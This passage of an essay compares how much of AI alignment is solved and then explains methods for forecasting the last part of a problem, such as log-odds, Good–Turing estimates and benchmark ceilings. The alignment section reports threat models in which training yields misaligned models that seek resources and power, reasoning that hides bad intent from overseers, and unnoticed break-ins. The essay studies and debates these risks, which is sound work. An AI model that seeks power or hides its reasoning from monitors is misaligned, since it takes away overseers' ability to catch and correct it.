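To choose between them, the author asked how far each field had got after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety had received 10,000 person-years of work by the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry reached that total in about 1950, when engineers had been test-firing captured German missiles and a Moon landing was still 19 years away. The author judged that alignment's progress falls between the two, so alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo.

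The 10 percent estimate comes from the author's own review of recent progress, and the essay calls it a gut feeling. The 20 percent estimate applies only if the total leaves out routine, detailed work that AI might soon do under supervision. With 10,000 person-years done, these figures imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Across the full range of estimates, the total could be between 18,000 and 270,000.

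According to the essay, the field is growing by about 20 percent a year, which would multiply the total work done by 2.5 in five years and raise the share of the problem solved from 10 percent to 25, or from 20 percent to 50. If growth rose to 50 percent a year, the total would quadruple and the share would reach 40 or 80 percent. The author doesn't think either is enough, and expects a long final stage in which researchers know what to do but are still slowly reducing the chance of failure.

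Five years may also be too long an estimate, since the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. One more year of 20 percent growth would take alignment from 10 percent solved to 12 percent. AI could speed up alignment research too, but the author is reluctant to let possibly misaligned AI models align their successors.

One commenter objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves far more than one in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. Contributions are also very unequal, so a few excellent people may matter more than the size of the field. The author replied that the 10 percent estimate is based mainly on progress in the last five years, which already includes those advantages. This is a fair defence, but it means the person-years contribute little to the estimate. The commenter also doubted that a more careful calculation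 would be worth the trouble, since its uncertainty would still be huge.

Person-years measure progress only if more of the same kind of work will solve the problem. Some researchers believe that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, requires a conceptual breakthrough that hardly anyone is working on. If they are right, most of the 10,000 person-years may contribute very little. The author finds this implausible but can't rule it out.

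### The case that a few unsolved problems decide the outcome

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, considers current models pretty well aligned. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this is weak evidence about future models, because researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Once models do things too complex for people to understand, researchers will lose the feedback they now use to find and fix faults.

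The misbehaviour seen so far has also been easy to recognise, partly because bad intentions appeared in the models' written reasoning. That may not last, since newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning without writing it out.

In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways in which training might produce a dangerously misaligned model, each with a rough chance of being catastrophic:

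- Learning to predict text might be enough to cause it (5 to 10 percent).
- Further training might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate (10 to 15 percent).
- Training on long projects in the real world, such as running a company, might reward models for gathering resources and power (20 to 25 percent).

He has since lowered his estimate for the first to between 1 and 5 percent. He says researchers have met only an easy form of the second and have barely encountered the third. So one of the three worries has mostly gone away, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the total risk if the midpoints of his ranges are added together.

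Michael Dickens (2026) uses the first steam-powered vehicle as an example in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built it in 1769 and allegedly crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes. Earlier steam engines pumped water and didn't need brakes. Cugnot could have added them afterwards, but Dickens argues that developers may get no second attempt with a superintelligence. A fault that would take a week to fix could be fatal if it first appears in a system nobody can stop.

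On this view, percent solved is a very poor measure of safety. Suppose there are ten separate problems, and each one left unsolved has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk starts at 99.9 percent. Solving five reduces it only to 97 percent, and solving nine reduces it to 50 percent. Solving the tenth removes the remaining risk, which is about as large a reduction as the first nine achieved together.

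### The case for steady reduction and correction

Other researchers expect developers to get many attempts at alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that progress has been very smooth and that new models are expensive and improve slowly during training, so no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. He concludes that developers can fail repeatedly, learn from it and still be all right. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models.

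Language models have also proved easier to align than many researchers feared. They learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, so developers don't have to specify those values from scratch. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme for the British government's ARIA agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

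Reducing the ordinary rate of misbehaviour helps a lot if developers can correct most failures. If AI systems have 1,000 serious failures a year and one in 100,000 can't be undone, the chance of an irreversible failure that year is about 1 percent. Halving the number of failures would halve that risk, as would catching half of the otherwise irreversible ones in time, so no single unsolved problem accounts for most of it.

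Commenters replied to Dickens that developers will first train many systems slightly weaker than a superintelligence, so the final step need not be large. Some also thought he had misread Olah's scale, which they took to measure total effort, including the effort needed to get a critical step right. A reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputed the claim that researchers have little evidence about the hard parts. It argued that today's models show an intelligent system doesn't have to pursue its goals ruthlessly.

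But even the optimists' estimates leave much of the problem unsolved. Dalrymple's revision cut his estimate about sevenfold, less than the tenfold cut that counts as one nine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an interviewer that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors, which would take at least six nines. Leike acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

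So the two sides mostly agree about current models but disagree about whether the hardest failures will first appear in a form that people can notice and survive. The 2026 incidents give some support to each side. People discovered both incidents, and the companies could investigate them and change their procedures. But Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, and the company found it only in July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Finding the break-in after three months was soon enough because the victims could repair the damage. Garriga-Alonso is right only if people also find the failures of much more capable models while the damage can still be repaired.

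## Methods for forecasting the remaining part

Forecasters can estimate how long the last part of a problem will take by extending a curve, judging how much of the problem is still undiscovered, or looking at how earlier projects ended. The half-life model, Amdahl's law and extreme value forecasting each suit one type of problem, but the methods below apply more widely. Each can still fail badly when the remaining work doesn't suit it, so a careful forecaster combines the results of several.

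### Choosing a scale

If a system's success rate rises from 90 to 95 percent in a year, a forecast of when it will reach 99.9 percent depends almost entirely on what the forecaster assumes will stay constant.

| What stays constant | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per year | 100% after one more year |
| Failures halve every year | 99.9% after 5.6 years |
| Failures fall with the square root of total effort | 99.9% after 2,500 times the effort |

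Failures have to fall from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, a factor of 50, or about 5.6 halvings (log₂ 50). Under the square-root rule, this takes 50², or 2,500, times the total effort so far. A team following that rule quadrupled its total effort to get from 90 to 95 percent. If that took one year and the team keeps adding the same amount of work each year, it will need over 3,300 more years.

The next year's result helps choose between these assumptions. A straight line predicts 100 percent, halving predicts 97.5, and the square-root rule with steady yearly work predicts about 96.2. On a test with 500 questions, chance typically moves a score in this range by at least 0.7 points, so one result could rule out the straight line but might not distinguish between the other two.

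Many forecasters use log-odds instead. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 90 percent is 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

Going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75 to the log-odds, and going from 95 to 99.9 percent adds 3.96. If the first step took a year, the second would take 5.3 years at the same pace. Near 100 percent, measuring progress in log-odds is almost the same as counting how many times the failure rate halves. Log-odds also work at the bottom of the scale, where going from 1 to 10 percent is the same distance as going from 90 to 99. A steady rise in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve when plotted as percentages.

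The method's main weakness is that it assumes a ceiling of 100 percent. Suppose 3 percent of the test's questions are faulty, so the highest possible score is 97. The system's success rate on the sound questions has then risen from 92.8 to 97.9 percent and will reach 99.9 percent in 2.3 years instead of 5.3, although its reported score will never pass 97.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

When the remainder consists of surprises, extending a curve doesn't help much, but the Good–Turing rule can estimate the chance of another surprise. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good applied the rule to code-breaking during the Second World War. Under the rule, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about equal to the share of events so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a company has recorded 10,000 incidents,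 and 120 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2 percent.

If a kind of incident occurs λ times, on average, in n incidents, the chance that it hasn't appeared is about e^(−λ). If it hasn't, the chance that it will be the next incident is λ/n. Multiplying these gives λe^(−λ)/n, and λe^(−λ) is also the chance that the kind has appeared exactly once. Summed over all kinds, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is therefore the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. The rule needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are, so ecologists can use it on bacteria, as *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) does.

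The estimate depends on how people sort the incidents. If Waymo's engineers divide closed freeway lanes into finer categories, for example, more kinds will appear only once. The rule also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so it doesn't cover a move to a new city. And it estimates the share of events that will be of unseen kinds rather than the number of those kinds. The 1.2 percent could come from 120 unseen kinds that each make up one incident in 10,000, or from 12,000 that each make up one in a million, which would take far longer to work through.

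A related formula predicts how many new kinds will turn up. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer that Good and George Toulmin later worked out. If Φ₁ is the number of species seen once, Φ₂ the number seen twice, and t the length of the new search divided by the length of the old one, the expected number of new species is

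tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For two more years, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75. For one more year, t is 0.5 and the sum is about 45, so the second extra year would add only about 30.

For four more years, t is 2, and the same figures give an absurd 8,388 new species. The powers of t grow so fast that chance variation in the counts dominates the result. Good and Toulmin's formula is reliable only until the new search is as long as the old one. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that a smoothed version can go further, up to a multiple of the original sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size, and that no method can do better in the worst case. But their guarantee only limits the error relative to the number of new observations, so if new kinds are rare, the error can still be larger than the number of new kinds.

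### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots how many different things people have found against how long they have searched. Where it flattens, forecasters often read off a ceiling. In October 2025 the researchers at Epoch AI drew one for AI models on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, the part of that mathematics benchmark below the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports how many problems GPT-5 solved at least once in up to 32 attempts at the whole set:

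| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling, so Epoch expected the share of problems solved to level off below 50 percent. To check, it chose ten problems GPT-5 hadn't solved and gave it another 100 attempts at each, but the model solved none. Epoch acknowledged that this result can't distinguish problems the model can't solve from those it would solve very rarely. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

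When Epoch added its runs from other models, 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent, had been solved at least once. It guessed that unlimited attempts by all the models would solve less than 70 percent. After allowing for errors in 10 percent of the problems, it concluded that 20 percent were probably beyond the models of the time.

The allowance for errors was much too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version released in June 2026 fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate for Tiers 1–3 at 43 percent and adjusts scores on the old version so that 57 percent is a perfect score. Models had already solved exactly that share between them. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since a model could still get credit on some faulty problems. But errors in the answer key may have caused much of the flattening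 that looked like a limit on the models.

Even with a perfect answer key, a fitted ceiling applies only to more of the same kind of search. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) states this condition for every ceiling it estimates. The paper projects 50 steps ahead and to infinity, but its test against known results supports the method's accuracy only about nine steps ahead. In Epoch's data, more attempts had almost stopped helping, but a new tool still helped. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system had.

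### Putting tests of different difficulty on one scale

A saturated test says little about further progress, and a new, harder test has no history to extend. Item response theory, which educators developed to compare students who sat different exams, offers a way around this. It gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b. The version in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is

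chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The guessing floor c is 0.25 for a question with four options and zero for a free-response question. The discrimination a sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When c = 0 and a = 1, the log-odds of success are θ − b.

Forecasters can link two tests through a model that has been run on both. Suppose model X scores 80 percent on an old test and 30 percent on a new one. Its log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85, so the new test is 2.23 units harder. Model Y has been run only on the old test, where it scored 95 percent, or 2.94 in log-odds. If the two tests have the same discrimination, its expected log-odds on the new test are 2.94 − 2.23 = 0.71, which is 67 percent.

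A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* connects this property to item response theory. If there is no guessing, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so a question that a model gets right 99 percent of the time gives about a 25th as much information as one it gets right half the time. Harder tests are therefore useful for tracking progress when models score near the top of an old one.

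The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It uses scores from 59 of them to rate 264 models on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark a slope, which is how much the log-odds of a model's score rise per index point. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40 to the log-odds, so it takes 2.40/0.21, or about 11, index points on ARC-AGI and 30 on WeirdML. If the best models gained 15 points a year, this would take about nine months on ARC-AGI and two years on WeirdML.

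*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first extends the trend in general ability, then uses an S-curve to convert ability into a score on the test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method behind Epoch's index, checked how well such a trend would have predicted later models. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, because models that reason before answering arrived just afterwards. In simulations, the researchers' method usually detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations with no acceleration.

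A single ability score cannot rank people and AI models correctly on every test, because most people do well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four skills instead of one, but only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test had a score. Its statistical model needed extra assumptions to produce an estimate, and four of its ten runs still placed human ability differently from the rest. It also had no ceilings for saturated tests, so it could treat a few faulty questions as extremely hard ones.

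### How past projects ended

None of these methods predicts trouble that hasn't yet shown up in the data. Forecasters can allow for it by basing their estimates on how long similar past projects (a reference class) took to finish.

Ford and Sterman's two chip projects took 2.4 and 1.8 times their planned length. A manager with a similar chip and a 50-week plan could expect it to take about 90 to 120 weeks. Two projects are far too few for a reliable range, but using it is probably better than assuming the plan will hold.

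The harder part of reference-class forecasting is choosing the class. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, groups self-driving cars, cancer and human-level AI as problems whose full size becomes visible only as people make progress. A car has to stay in its lane before its builders can learn about windblown rubbish, and it has to deal with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to meet fire crews. On that basis the author expected human-level AI to take decades, but also warned that particular tasks could be solved unexpectedly quickly. The ARC-AGI puzzles were, and the Human Genome Project officially finished two years before its deadline.

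Grouping projects by the type of work that remains makes a more useful reference class than grouping them by subject. Household robots, for example, are better compared with self-driving cars than with ARC-AGI. All three involve AI, but robots and cars have to cope with the real world, while models could practise for ARC-AGI on computer-generated puzzles. The class should also include projects that finished on time, which people write about less than those that went badly.

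### How long a trend will last

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) against assuming that a trend is about to level off. Exponential growth must eventually slow, but not necessarily when someone makes a forecast. Year after year, UN forecasters wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power would.

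Alexander's main example is METR's time horizons. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to them in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that growth had passed its midpoint in June 2025. Their curve fitted the horizons in hours much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison wasn't fair, because METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Alexander points out that the next model released after their analysis departed from the S-curve. But Ge and colleagues had said that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

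Early data give little indication of where an S-curve will level off. When a logistic curve is at 10 percent of its ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the exponential it started on. METR's estimates for single models are much too uncertain to show a gap that small.

If a forecaster knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of

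T / (T + s)

of lasting at least another s years. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. Its chance of ending within two years was therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it was only 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and its chance of ending within two years was about 55 percent. A trend could also end by accelerating. The law can't apply to percent done, which has to stop at 100, but it can apply to the log-odds or the failure rate.

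Forecasts based on knowledge of the process, when anyone has it, are better than those based on Lindy's law, as Alexander agrees. By 2019 the last gaps in the human genome had lasted 16 years, so the law gave them only a 16 percent chance of closing within three more. Nearly all of them had closed by 2022. A biologist who knew about the new long-read sequencing machines could have made a much better forecast.

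When the remaining part of a problem needs a new idea, the rate of past breakthroughs gives a rough guide to how long it might take. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps towards today's language models, including modern deep learning in 2010 and three more in 2017, 2022 and 2024, or about one every five years since 2010. But people choose such lists in hindsight, and the next breakthrough may not solve the problem in question.

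### A mixed forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know what kind of remainder is left can give each kind a probability, estimate how long the work would take in each case, and average the results:

chance of finishing by a date = sum over kinds of (probability of the kind × chance of finishing by then if it is that kind).

Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 2 percent of insurance claims and its owner wants to cut that to 0.2 percent, which would add one more nine of reliability. All the numbers in this table are invented, but the row for a missing tool assumes that one in four of the breakthroughs on Alexander's list would be useful, or one every 20 years on average.

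| Kind of remainder | Probability | Done in 1 year | Done in 3 years | Done in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard per nine | 30% | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Ever harder | 25% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Blocked until a new tool arrives | 20% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| Faults in the yardstick | 15% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Quickly falling | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| **Combined** | **100%** | **21%** | **52%** | **75%** |

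The middle forecast is a little under three years, but giving only that number would omit a one-in-four chance that the work will take more than ten. About half of that risk comes from the possibility that the system needs a new tool.

The probabilities are guesses, and the average makes sense only if the remainder is mostly of one kind. If the team has to finish several kinds, the work is done only when the slowest part is. If two independent parts each have a 50 percent chance of being done within three years, the chance that both are done by then is only 25 percent.

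Early evidence can improve the guesses:

| Kind of remainder | Early signs |
|---|---|
| Equally hard per nine | Each tenfold cut in failures takes about as much work as the last |
| Ever harder | Each cut takes more work, and many failures are still the first of their kind |
| Blocked until a new tool arrives | The same sound cases fail on every attempt, and a different method solves some at once |
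| Faults in the yardstick | Good systems give the same "wrong" answer, and experts who check it agree with them |
| Quickly falling | Each cut takes less time, and tools from earlier work do more of what is left |

Checking where recent gains came from also helps. If a model's score rises because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only sometimes, it has become more consistent. If it solves problems no model had solved before, which Epoch suggested watching for on FrontierMath, it has gained a new ability, and a ceiling fitted to older models no longer applies.

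To update the forecast, the forecaster multiplies each kind's probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence if the remaining part were of that kind, then rescales the results to total 100 percent. Suppose experts review 100 of the system's apparent mistakes on insurance claims and find that 99 are real. This nearly rules out a faulty measure. The chance of finishing within one year falls from 21 to 11 percent, while the chance of finishing within ten years falls only from 75 to 70 percent.
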